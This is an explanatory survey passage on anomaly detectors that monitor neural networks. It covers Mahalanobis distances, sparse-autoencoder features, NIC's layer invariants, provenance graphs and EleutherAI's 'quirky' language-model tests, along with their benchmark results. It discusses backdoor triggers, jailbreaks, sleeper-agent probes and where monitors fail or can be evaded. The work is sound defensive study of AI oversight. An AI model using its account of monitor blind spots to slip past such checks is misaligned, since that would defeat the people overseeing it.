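Image researchers originally fitted one average per class, with a shared Σ, and used the distance to the nearest average. *MahaVar* (2026) describes two later refinements. Relative Mahalanobis distance compares this distance with the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data, which helps detect anomalies that resemble the training data. The other refinement first scales every activation vector to the same length, so that the vectors fit the Gaussian assumption better.

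Yahiaoui and colleagues compared their cluster boxes with these methods on a standard benchmark. It tests whether a detector can separate a classifier's familiar images from "far" ones, such as photographs of textures, and from "near" ones, which show similar objects that belong to none of its classes. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet-1K has 1,000. These are the AUROCs for a common type of image network:

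| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, far | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster boxes, counting violations | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.951 | 0.786 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.743 | 0.554 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.864 | 0.770 |
| Distance to nearest stored examples | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.711 |

The boxes do best although they ignore correlations within each cluster. They also use information from earlier layers, which the researchers found helped with far images but not reliably with near ones. The type of network also matters. On a network based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.79 on near images and the boxes reached 0.82.

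None of these detectors would be reliable enough to use on near images. At a threshold that catches 95% of the near images for ImageNet-1K, the boxes also flag 66% of the familiar images.

### The Gaussian model on language models

Texts vary in length, so the designer of a monitor has to choose which tokens to use. A common choice is to average the activations over all the tokens and fit the Gaussian to the averages. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that this can hide anomalies. If a neuron's activation is normally 5 on every token, a text on which it alternates between 0 and 10 has the same average and gets the same score.

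Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested the Mahalanobis distance as an addition to a guard model, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They trained the guard on a restricted dataset and tested it on seven kinds of bad behaviour that the dataset did not contain. They fitted a Gaussian to the activations of the guard's last hidden layer on safe training conversations, then added a conversation's distance from that Gaussian to the guard's own score.

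At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard caught 38.8% of the bad ones on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%. Detection improved most for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), rising from 46.3% to 64.7%. Detection of insecure code rose only from zero to 1.8%. The distance helped most where the activations lay far from the line along which the guard separated familiar safe conversations from unsafe ones. It adds little if the guard's activations for a new failure closely resemble those for familiar conversations.

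In the same study, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the detector's trusted data. The guard alone flagged none of them, but the combination flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut this false-alarm rate to 7.6%, with no loss in average detection. The fix is easy if someone notices the problem, but 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%, and each unanticipated kind of benign input would need its own fix.

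The activations in this experiment come from the guard, which reads a finished conversation. They show whether the conversation looks unusual to the guard, but not whether the model that wrote the answers produced them in an unusual way. To detect that, the monitor would have to record the answering model's activations.

### Features that never fire

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or the name of a city. If so, people could judge whether an invariant expressed in features makes sense, which they can't do for one expressed in unnamed neurons.

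For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

z = f(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

where f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that most of z is zero for any given token.

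The simplest invariant is then "this feature never fires". In the expense-claims company, a feature for falsified receipts might never fire on the 1,000 trusted claims, and its first activation would be worth investigating. But a feature for volcanoes may never fire on them either, and it would fire on the first claim for a guided tour of Mount Etna. With tens of thousands of features, many will be inactive only because their subject never came up in the trusted claims. The staff can at least use the features' names to sort these cases, as programmers do with Daikon's output.

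Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a softer version that weights features by their rarity. If feature i fires on a share pᵢ of the autoencoder's training examples, their "energy score" is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where s is the typical reconstruction error. A feature that fires half of the time has a weight of log 1 = 0. One that fires once in a thousand has a weight of about 6.9. As pᵢ approaches zero the weight grows without limit, which brings back the strict rule that the feature must never fire. The reconstruction term covers activations that the known features can't describe at all.

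The researchers trained a small language model on simple stories without spelling mistakes and then gave it stories with typos. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than on the clean versions. With typos in 80% of the words, a threshold two standard deviations above the average score caught 99.8% of the altered stories and flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. With typos in 20% of the words, the AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.762 for the Mahalanobis distance.

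A story with many spelling mistakes is unusual but benign, so a monitor in ordinary use would have to tolerate typos. Suresh and colleagues regard the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers, and they found that typos also lower models' scores on knowledge tests. But some of the extra features could represent the misspellings themselves, which would be an accurate response to the text.

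Their jailbreak experiment is closer to what a safety monitor has to do. They ran nearly 10,000 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and compared the prompts that worked with those the model refused. Successful jailbreaks activated more features at the last token of the prompt. However, a detector that used only the number of extra features correctly classified 67.4% of the successful prompts and 68.0% of the unsuccessful ones, where guessing would give 50%.

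The autoencoder for this model has 65,536 features for a layer of 4,096 numbers. Computing them takes about 268 million multiplications per token, roughly 3% of what the model itself needs. The features also depend on the random numbers that start the autoencoder's training, so a feature that never fires in one autoencoder may have no exact counterpart in another. Suresh and colleagues retrained theirs from three other starting points and got nearly the same distributions of energy scores each time. This suggests that the overall score depends little on the starting point, but a rule about a single feature holds only for the autoencoder that produced it.

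## Invariants between layers

An input can look normal at every layer and still take an abnormal route through the network. The table below shows four neurons in each of two consecutive layers of a network that reads handwritten digits. Ma, Liu and colleagues used these illustrative numbers when they presented their detector *NIC* (neural-network invariant checking, 2019).

| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
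|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | 20, 30, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Normal 0 | 0, 30, 40, 0 | 30, 60, 50, 0 |
| Altered 1 | 22, 34, 0, 0 | 28, 54, 46, 0 |

The altered image is a 1 that an attacker has changed so that the network misclassifies it. Its activations in layer 1 are close to those of a normal 1, and its activations in layer 2 are close to those of a normal 0. Each pattern is normal on its own, so a monitor that scores each layer separately would probably pass the image. But on normal images, the layer 1 pattern for a 1 never leads to the layer 2 pattern for a 0, and only an invariant that covers both layers can express this.

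NIC is the most complete attempt so far to transfer invariant checking from software to neural networks. Ma and colleagues built it to catch adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

### Hijacked paths and corrupted values

Ma and colleagues started from two kinds of attack on ordinary programs. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the program jump to instructions that it should not execute at that point. One defence is to list the permitted jumps. In their example, only two lines of a program may call a certain function, and a call from anywhere else fails a check. In state corruption, the program follows its normal path but works with wrong values, which an assertion such as `n >= 0` may catch.

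A simple network has no jumps, but Ma and colleagues treat ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, as a branch in a program because it contains a choice. An attack that changes which neurons are active therefore changes the path, as hijacking does in a program, while one that only changes how strongly the same neurons respond corrupts the values.

In NIC, "provenance" means how the active neurons of one layer lead to those of the next. NIC has a value invariant for each layer, which describes that layer's activations, and a provenance invariant for each pair of consecutive layers.

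The analogy is imperfect because NIC has to learn the permitted activation patterns from examples, and an unfamiliar combination may be harmless. A programmer can work out the permitted jumps from the code, at least approximately, so a jump outside the list is strong evidence of an attack. NIC's invariants are also statistical, measuring how well an input fits the benign data instead of either holding or failing.

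### Building the invariants

NIC leaves the monitored network unchanged and learns only from benign inputs. For the value invariants, it runs the network on these inputs, records each layer's activations, and fits a one-class support vector machine (SVM) to them. This is a method for drawing a boundary around examples of a single kind. In the version that NIC uses, the score of a new activation vector x has the form

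s(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

The xᵢ are benign examples that training selects, and the αᵢ are their weights. Each term is largest at its own example and shrinks with distance from it, at a rate set by γ. The score is therefore high near benign examples and negative where the terms sum to less than the threshold ρ.

Unlike the Gaussian model's boundary, this one can have almost any shape and can enclose several separate regions. Ma and colleagues compared it with alternatives on a digit classifier, using a simple attack called FGSM that changes every pixel slightly. An SVM with a linear boundary detected 22% of the altered images, one with a polynomial boundary detected 89%, and the version above detected all of them.

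Provenance is harder to describe because two layers together have so many neurons. One tested layer had 802,816, so a pair of that size would produce vectors of 1.6 million numbers, far too many to learn from the available images. NIC shortens these vectors by attaching to each layer a small classifier that predicts the final label from that layer's activations alone. Training adjusts only the attached classifier, not the network's own weights.

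If pₗ(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier at layer l gives to the labels, the provenance invariant for layers l and l + 1 is a one-class SVM fitted to the combined list

[pₗ(x), pₗ₊₁(x)]

For a network that recognises ten digits, this list has only 20 numbers.

Ma and colleagues explain the idea with a network that distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. An early layer detects simple features such as beaks, wings, teeth, feathers and fur. The classifier attached to it links beaks and feathers to birds, wings and fur to bats, and teeth, fur and a tail to dogs. The next layer detects broader features, such as four legs or two wings. Its classifier links four legs to dogs, but two wings fit both birds and bats. On benign images, the two predictions may therefore be "bat" and "bat", "dog" and "dog", or "bat" and then "bird". "Dog" followed by "bird" would violate the invariant, which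 allows layers to disagree only in ways that also occur on benign images.

Finally, another one-class SVM uses the scores from all the invariants to decide whether to raise an alarm. A network with R hidden layers (the layers between input and output) needs R value invariants and R − 1 provenance invariants, or 2R − 1 in total. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, consider both training and checking slow because there are so many invariants. In Ma and colleagues' own measurements, NIC added less than 10% to the running time of small networks and 18% to 28% to that of large ones. The added time is limited partly because NIC can check one layer while the network computes the next.

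The attached classifiers make provenance manageable by keeping only what each layer's activations suggest about the label, which discards a lot of other information. This suits adversarial examples, because if an image starts out looking like a dog and ends up classified as a bird, the predicted label must change at some layer. It suits the shortcut in the expense-claims example less well, because the shortcut can lead to the correct answer. The attached classifiers might then predict approval at every layer, just as they do for ordinary claims. The shortcut could still violate a provenance invariant if the evidence for approval built up unusually early, but this isn't guaranteed.

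### What NIC caught

In 2019, Ma and colleagues tested NIC on 11 types of attack and 13 image classifiers, with 100 adversarial images for each combination they tried. The attacks included small changes to every pixel, large changes to a few pixels, and imitations of dirt on the lens or a change in lighting. One attack used a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

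NIC caught all the adversarial images in most tests and over 90% in almost every test (the lowest figure was 89%). It flagged at most about 4% of benign images on digits, faces and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied, the false alarm rate ranged from 7.2% to 15.9% depending on the network, which would be too high for many uses. The researchers summarise this rate as below 15%.

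They also ran each kind of invariant alone. These are the shares of adversarial images caught in four of the tests:

| Attack | Provenance only | Value only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, small changes to every pixel | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| ImageNet, large changes to a few pixels | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| ImageNet, smallest change that works | 81% | 53% | 90% |
| Faces, backdoor trigger | 100% | 46% | 100% |

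Small changes to every pixel shift many activations in the first few layers. Most neurons there are active for any image, so the path barely changes and the value invariants account for nearly all of the detection. Large changes to a few pixels leave most of an early layer's activations unchanged but activate unusual neurons in later layers. In the third row, neither kind of invariant is enough by itself.

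The two kinds of invariant also raise different false alarms. On faces, the provenance invariants flagged 0.2% of benign images, the value invariants flagged 2.2%, and the combination flagged 2.4%. On one of the digit classifiers, the rates were 1.8%, 1.9% and 3.7%. Using both kinds of invariant improved detection, but in both cases the combined false alarm rate was the sum of the two separate rates.

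The backdoor test is the closest to AI safety concerns because the abnormal behaviour is already in the model. The attackers had retrained part of a face recognition network, which chooses among 2,622 names, to output "A. J. Buckley" whenever a small stamp appeared on the photograph. On a typical unstamped photograph of the actor Mark Pellegrino, the classifiers at layers 17 and 18 gave his name probabilities of 89% and 90%. With the stamp added, the layer 17 classifier still gave Pellegrino 87%, but the layer 18 classifier gave Buckley 93%.

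Such an abrupt switch is easy to detect, and it arises partly because the attackers changed the weights only at particular layers, so the activations looked normal up to that point. If a model acquired a backdoor while all its layers were training, the change might build up over many layers in steps too small to violate any one provenance invariant. A violation also doesn't show what caused it, and Ma and colleagues note that NIC cannot distinguish a network with a backdoor from one that is merely vulnerable to altered images.

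In tests, an attacker who knew everything about the NIC detector could still evade it, though with more effort.

Later tests by other researchers gave less consistent results. The reviewers behind *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) ran eight detectors under the same conditions, with NIC flagging about 10% of benign images. Against attackers who could see the network's weights but did not know about the detector, NIC caught on average

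- 99.8% of altered handwritten digits
- 85.7% of altered house numbers photographed from the street
- 78.7% of altered CIFAR-10 images
- 100% of altered images from a reduced version of ImageNet.

NIC had the highest average detection rate of the eight detectors on each dataset, although several others had lower false alarm rates. But Ma and colleagues had reported that NIC caught every FGSM image on CIFAR-10 with about 4% false alarms. In the review it caught between 44% and 87%, depending on how large the changes to the images were, with more than twice as many false alarms. It did worse still against attacks that did not use the network's weights, catching 58.2% on average, while two other detectors caught about 90%.

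The reviewers used their own networks and the same SVM settings for every dataset, so careful tuning might close some of the gap. The perfect score on the reduced ImageNet is also odd, because these images are more varied than CIFAR-10's and the network classified only 65% of them correctly. The results seem to depend heavily on the network and the settings, and a user who has no examples of attacks would struggle to judge the settings.

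### Recording the path as a graph

NIC compares only neighbouring layers and reduces each to a prediction. A more recent approach keeps the individual neurons and the connections between them. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich et al., 2025) introduced "inference provenance graphs", modelled on the audit logs of operating systems. These logs record which program opened which file or started another program, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. *DeepProv* used the graphs mainly to find and repair the parts of a network that make it vulnerable. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, April 2026) used them to build a detector.

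NeuroTrace builds one graph for each input during the forward pass. Each neuron in a simple layer is a node, while image-processing layers have one node per channel to keep the graph manageable. A node stores the average of its activations, their overall magnitude and the share that are zero. NeuroTrace leaves out nodes whose activations are below a threshold. It draws an edge wherever one node contributes to another in a later layer, and labels the edge with the corresponding weight. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the graph has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges.

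A second network then classifies the graph. It updates each node's description three times by averaging information from the node's neighbours, so that information spreads across several layers. It then averages all the nodes into a single vector and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial.

Unlike NIC, NeuroTrace needs labelled attacks. For each type of attack on CIFAR-10, Ben Hmida and Khan trained the detector on 800 benign and 800 adversarial graphs and tested it on 200 of each. This is supervised learning, so NeuroTrace doesn't infer invariants from trusted runs.

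When the researchers trained and tested the detector on the same type of attack, the AUROC was at least 0.994 for all six types. At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign images, the detector caught 89% to 99% of the adversarial ones. A single detector trained on all six types did even better, making the correct decision at least 99.75% of the time.

Testing on attacks missing from the training data is more informative for a monitor that has to catch unfamiliar behaviour. Ben Hmida and Khan trained one detector on attacks that use the network's weights and tested it on attacks that use only its outputs, then did the reverse. Between 96.7% and 100% of the decisions were correct. This is encouraging, but the published rates rise in steps of one thirtieth, which suggests that each test had only about 30 images of each kind, far too few to measure a false alarm rate of 1%.

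The attacks were also unusually strong: they could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, compared with about 3% to 13% for comparable attacks on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 review. NeuroTrace may therefore be detecting the visible noise rather than a change in processing. All of these attacks tried to produce a wrong label, so the results provide little evidence about whether NeuroTrace can detect a model reaching an acceptable answer by an unacceptable process.

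It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributes. The edge weights are the same for every input, so two graphs from one network differ only in which nodes are active and how strongly. A detector that used only the node values might do just as well. Ben Hmida and Khan list this comparison as future work, along with tests against attackers who know about the detector.

They do compare NeuroTrace with CIGA, an earlier graph method that, like NIC, learns only from benign inputs. According to Ben Hmida and colleagues, CIGA keeps the neurons that matter most for the network's prediction and fits one-class classifiers to the resulting graphs. It caught 90.0% to 99.5% of the adversarial images, depending on the attack, and NeuroTrace caught 98.3% to 99.8%. The comparison gives no false alarm rates. NeuroTrace also had the advantage of training on labelled attacks, so CIGA's figures may be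 more relevant to a monitor that can learn only from trusted runs.

The time and storage the method needs are another obstacle. In one part of their paper, Ben Hmida and Khan report that extracting a graph from the CIFAR-10 network takes 15 to 25 milliseconds, but their table of measurements lists 16 to 21 seconds. The slower figure fits their recommendation to use the method mainly for offline work, such as investigating incidents. Each graph also takes up about 5 megabytes, even though the network is tiny compared with a modern language model.

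## Tests on language models with a known quirk

To test whether a monitor can catch a model reaching acceptable answers in an unacceptable way, researchers need to know which process the model used on each input, but they normally don't. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, addressed this problem by training two processes into the same model. In December 2023 it published results on "quirky" language models, which it had fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) to answer correctly if a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow a fixed faulty rule if it began with "Bob:".

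The rule differs from task to task. As an invented example, suppose Bob adds numbers without carrying. He gets 75 for 47 + 38, which is wrong, but he gets 42 + 35 right because it needs no carrying. On the second sum, the model gives the same answer for Alice and Bob but reaches it in different ways, so checking the output would not reveal the difference.

The researchers fit a detector only to easy Alice prompts, then test whether it can tell hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts. The gap in difficulty imitates a practical situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but want the monitor for questions they can't check. In a task about city populations, for instance, smaller cities count as harder.

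Like NIC, the 2023 detector attached a small classifier to each layer. The classifiers were trained on easy Alice prompts, and the detector computed an anomaly score from their predictions on new prompts. The detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, and nearly 0.99 on the tasks where the models had become strongly quirky.

These figures are hard to interpret because of the names. Every trusted prompt and every normal test prompt contained "Alice", and no anomalous prompt did. A detector could therefore score perfectly by checking for "Alice", which is an accidental property of the trusted set and has nothing to do with how the model answers. EleutherAI itself pointed out the problem and built a harder version of the test.

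### Sixteen names of each kind

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. They divided the prompts as follows:

| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Names | First 4 Alice-like names | Last 12 names of each kind |
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Correct way to answer | As Alice | As Alice or as Bob, depending on the name |

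The model trained on all 32 names, so it could learn which group each belongs to, but the detector gets only four of them. Normal test prompts now also contain names the detector hasn't seen, so an unfamiliar name no longer marks a prompt as anomalous.

With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and made it much worse on many other tasks. Some of the success in 2023 therefore probably came from the name.

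Johnston and colleagues ran the test on two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024), and fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. Five tasks were arithmetic. The other tasks were to determine which hemisphere a city is in, how large its population is, whether an answer to a science question is right (SciQ), whether a text is positive or negative (sentiment), and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI).

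### Judging one prompt at a time

In online detection, the detector has only the trusted set and must judge each new prompt alone. This corresponds to a high-stakes use, in which the monitor has to catch a bad action the first time it occurs. Johnston and colleagues combined several kinds of recorded features with several scores:

| Features | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
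| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Probe's own score | 0.642 | – |
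| Rephrased question | Change in the answer | 0.506 | – |

The local outlier factor compares how densely the trusted activations are packed around a new point with how densely they are packed around its nearest neighbours. A point in a sparse region next to a dense cluster gets a high score. Unlike the Gaussian model, this method doesn't require the trusted activations to form a single cloud. A normalising flow is a network that reversibly converts activations into numbers with a simpler distribution.

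The last two rows use different kinds of methods from the others. The misconception probe is a classifier that the researchers trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements. For the other method, they inserted "One answer is no", repeated the question, and measured how much the model's answer changed. This method did no better than guessing.

The number of new features comes closest in the study to counting broken invariants, since it is the number of "this feature never fires" rules that a new prompt breaks. It did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. One handicap was that the autoencoders came from the Llama model before fine-tuning, so they may have lacked a feature for a distinction that fine-tuning introduced, such as the one between the two groups of names.

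Small differences in this table mean little. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, EleutherAI's first research update reports 0.871, whereas the table has 0.816. In the update, the score also depends heavily on which layers the detector uses. On the population task, that detector averaged 0.635 when it scored layers separately, but reached 1.000 when it combined the scores from all layers.

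The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral picked up more than just wrong answers, which is encouraging for the basic idea. Its AUROC was 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, against 0.790 where their answers differ.

### Judging a whole batch

Offline detection also uses the new prompts as a batch, without labels showing which are anomalous. The best offline score is called quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted ones vary equally in every direction, then finds directions in which the new batch varies much more. The score is a compromise between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most excess variation.

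An idealised calculation shows why this can help. Suppose a layer has 4,096 numbers that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and Bob prompts differ from Alice prompts only by a shift of 6 in one direction. For Alice prompts, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. The shift adds only 36 to the mean, so the AUROC is about 0.61. Measuring along the shifted direction alone would separate the two groups almost perfectly. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the variance in that direction is 10 instead of 1, so the direction stands out if there are enough prompts. A monitor that counts violations can likewise easily miss a few meaningful ones among thousands of invariants that occasionally fail for unimportant reasons.

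Quantum entropy on activations averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. The averages hide most of what happened. These are the results by task, with scores combined across layers:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 each | 1.000 each |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.538 |
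| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386 |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Llama's 0.791 is the average of five perfect scores and five that average 0.58, so it does not describe how well any single Llama detector performs.

SciQ is a poor test for either model. By accident, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions would rate a correct "false" as anomalous, which could explain why Llama's score was below 0.5.

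On NLI, SciQ and hemisphere, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. Leaving out these three tasks raises the average for Llama to 0.90. But Llama had learned the quirk on the population task, where the detector was barely better than guessing, and on sentiment, where the detector reached 0.789. In its second update, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. That conclusion seems right, though only two of these five tasks support it.

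The advantage of working offline also depends on the anomalies being numerous and alike. In the idealised layer, if only one prompt in a thousand came from Bob, the shift would raise the variance in its direction from 1 to 1.04, which is too small a change to notice. EleutherAI's researchers expected the offline problem to be easier here because Bob has a single strategy. A batch would help less if every anomaly were of a new type. Access to the batch is also not enough by itself. On Mistral, one offline score compared how well each prompt fitted two Gaussians, one estimated from the trusted prompts and the other from the new ones. It averaged 0.828, no better than the online detectors.

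### The same tasks defeat most detectors

Combining several detectors helps only if they fail on different inputs, and detectors based on activations mostly fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and those of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 between those of the Mahalanobis distance and the count of new autoencoder features. The match is surprising because these methods define an invariant quite differently. On this evidence, the choice of invariant matters less than whether the activations contain a usable difference between normal and anomalous inputs.

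The researchers measured that difference directly. For each layer they computed

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activation vectors for the two kinds of test prompt, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations. S is large if the two groups lie far apart compared with the spread of the prompts. No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1, SciQ being the main exception. The idealised layer gives similar thresholds: an S of 0.01 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63 for the Mahalanobis distance, and an S of 0.1 to 0.999. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation does show how a modest change in separation can take a detector from nearly useless to nearly perfect.

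Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's, which explains much of the detectors' poorer performance on it. EleutherAI also found that Llama was less confident in its answers on the non-arithmetic tasks and, on Bob prompts, more biased towards the correct answer. Weaker quirks tended to be harder to detect, but most detectors also did badly on the sentiment task, where Llama was clearly quirky.

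Computing S requires a collection of known Bob prompts, and anyone who had those could train a classifier on them instead. EleutherAI tried the total variance of the model's outputs as a substitute that needs no labels, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation (R² = 0.21). A user with a trusted set and a new model therefore has no good way to tell in advance whether the monitor will perform as it did on Mistral's arithmetic or as it did on Llama's population questions.

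Llama is the more capable of the two models, so Johnston and colleagues raise the worrying possibility that detection gets harder as models improve. But they note that earlier work on a different detection task found the opposite, and two models are too few to settle the question. The choice of model also mattered for images. In a small experiment by EleutherAI, the Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial images with an AUROC of around 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on one built to resist such attacks.

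### Recording what the answer depended on

An activation can be unusual without affecting the answer, and an ordinary-looking one can be decisive. Attribution tries to record the effect instead of the value. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each head, the researchers asked how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. Running the model again for every head would be slow, so they used an estimate called attribution patching:

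change in s ≈ (ā − a) · ∂s/∂a

Here s is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", a is the head's activation vector, and ā is its average. The derivative measures how sensitive s is to each number in a. "Probe shift" in the online table applies the same idea to a classifier attached to an intermediate layer.

Attribution-based features didn't consistently beat plain activations, although they seem closer to the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection because they describe which parts of the network the answer relied on. The two were about equal on Mistral, and attribution did worse on Llama. Offline, quantum entropy reached 0.936 on Mistral's activations and at most 0.864 on the attribution-based features.

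Attribution sometimes succeeded where activations failed. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 on attribution features and 0.513 on activations. The correlation between this attribution detector and the Mahalanobis distance on activations was only 0.60, so attribution supplies partly independent information. Johnston and colleagues found several cases in which activations were at chance and attribution was modestly above it, and far fewer of the reverse. But simply joining the two sets of features, or averaging their scores, gave no overall improvement, so benefiting from both would require knowing which detector to trust on which task.

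After the Llama results, EleutherAI lowered the priority of this line of work until it had a substantially new approach. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports that a later approach, which uses the model's weights, separates the personas in quirky models.

### A faulty rule with a simple cue

It is unclear what the detectors picked up, even where they scored perfectly. Mistral failed to learn the quirk on modular addition, so its answers hardly depended on the name, but quantum entropy still separated the two groups of prompts with an AUROC of 1.000. The model may have processed the groups differently with little effect on its answers. It is at least as likely that the activations encoded which group a name belonged to, and that the detector responded to that. Using sixteen names makes the original shortcut harder to use, but the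 model must still represent the distinction somewhere to follow the rule.

Another experiment in EleutherAI's first update suggests that the real difference in processing might be small. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and estimated the effect of swapping activations between them. On several tasks, a single connection between the last two layers appeared to play a large part in switching from Alice's answer to Bob's. This method needs known Bob prompts, so it can't serve as a detector. The researchers had also considered that the model might compute both answers every time and choose between them at the end. If so, only the choice would be new on Bob prompts. The faulty calculation would also run on the trusted prompts, so every invariant learned from them would allow for it.

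The AUROC also doesn't measure the effect of difficulty, because both groups of test prompts are hard. If hard questions in general score far above the easy ones in the trusted set, a company that had set its alarm threshold on the easy ones would get many false alarms. On the population task, plots of Mistral's activations showed a clear shift between easy and hard Alice prompts, as well as the one between Alice and Bob.

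Finally, Bob is mistaken rather than dishonest. The model follows a faulty rule whenever a certain kind of name appears, and its training never rewarded making Bob prompts look like Alice prompts internally. Deception might be easier or harder to detect, and the misconception probe gives a small reason not to guess which. Johnston and colleagues modelled the probe on one that Anthropic had used to catch "sleeper agents", which are language models with a backdoor. The original worked well on those models, but the adapted version scored only 0.642 on Mistral's quirks.

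## Comparing runs through weights and reference models

On the quirky models, detectors that scored activations in quite different ways mostly failed on the same tasks, so another score for the same activations might not help much. Three recent methods instead compare the model with slightly altered copies of itself, a second model trained to imitate it, or the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. They still look for a relation that holds on ordinary inputs and fails on anomalous ones, but the relation comes from the weights or from training, so nobody has to guess which properties of the activations matter.

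### Altering the weights slightly

Suppose a tiny random change to the expense-claims model's weights disturbs its comparison between the amount and the limit. The model's confidence then drops on every ordinary claim at once. Its confidence stays the same on claims from the employee it always approves, because it doesn't use the comparison for those. Another change might disturb the shortcut for that employee without affecting ordinary claims.

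Functional attribution, which Keenan and colleagues describe in a summary for the machine learning conference ICML, uses small changes to a model's weights to test whether the model processes a new input in the same way as trusted ones. They first run the original model and record its answer. Then they compute the loss on that answer under many altered versions of the weights. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, so 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 90% and 1.0 to 37%. Because the method uses the model's own answer, it doesn't require the correct one.

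The list of losses for one input is its loss trace. Here are invented traces for two trusted claims and two new ones, over five versions of the weights:

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with A | Correlation with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |
| Trusted B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | – |
| New, ordinary | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
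| New, shortcut | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The score of a new input x is its average correlation with the n trusted inputs z₁ to zₙ:

score(x) = (1/n) Σ corr(ℓₓ, ℓ_zᵢ)

where ℓ stands for a loss trace. The ordinary claim scores 0.75 and the shortcut scores 0, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the shortcut.

The losses on the shortcut claim also fluctuate more, which correlation doesn't measure. Keenan and colleagues found that losses on backdoored inputs often fluctuate more, so one variant of the score penalises differences in the size of the fluctuations. For image classifiers, they also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, since the losses on a normal picture of a cat only need to correlate with those on other cat pictures.

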